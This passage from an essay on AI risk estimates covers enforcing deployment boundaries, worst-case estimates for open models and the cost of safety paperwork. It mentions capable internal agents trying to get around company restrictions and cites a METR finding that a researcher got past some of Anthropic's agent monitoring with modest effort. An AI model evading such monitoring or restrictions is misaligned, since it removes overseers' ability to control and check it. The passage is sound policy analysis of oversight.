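A company's internal agents are a harder case. The company owns the computers, so it can restrict accounts and record what agents do. But its staff want agents to do more each month, and a capable agent might try to get around the restrictions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers only 16 February to 16 March 2026. Dates like these make the period easy to observe, but a company can't simply apply the result to a model it starts using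 in April.

Enforcement inside a company also needs testing by someone trying to defeat it. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers got past some of the monitoring Anthropic uses on its agents with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard. An estimate that relied on the monitoring would need to account for both the weakness and why it may not matter yet, and someone would have to repeat the test for more capable models.

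An estimate that covers only approved uses of an openly released model can't meet the conditions on enforcement and detection. The alternative is a worst-case estimate, like the one OpenAI attempted for gpt-oss, which includes every later use in the class, so there is no boundary to enforce.

### Whether the conditions reward paperwork

These requirements might favour companies that write cautious documents over companies that build safe systems. A large developer can hire people to keep registers of assumptions, while a small one may have to take an engineer off safety work to do it. Delay can also do harm. If a taxi service would prevent ten serious injuries a month, delaying its start by six months to write documents would mean sixty more serious injuries.

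Some evidence supports the worry about paperwork. Anthropic got the highest score in SaferAI's comparison in December 2025, when its bioweapon filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for about seven months. The comparison covered written commitments, so it couldn't have detected that the filters were off.

A document alone can't satisfy the conditions on enforcement and detection. Anthropic could have described its filters in detail and still failed a simple test message, and sending that message would have taken much less work than most of the paperwork. This suggests reviewers should spend more time trying to break a boundary and less time assessing how well the developer describes it.

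The amount of work can also depend on the stakes. Drouin and colleagues ask for more justification when an estimate is close to the limit than when it is far below it. A page might be enough for an assistant that answers questions about office policy. The taxi company could begin with a few cars in a small area while it collects evidence for a larger service. Whoever approves the larger service should count the injuries that delaying it would cause.

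The conditions would still burden small developers. A company could also meet all six for a trivial class and advertise the result, but the rule that the decision can't be wider than the class protects against this. A developer that studied only its safest product would get permission to release only that product, so it would have a reason to study the deployments it wants to sell.
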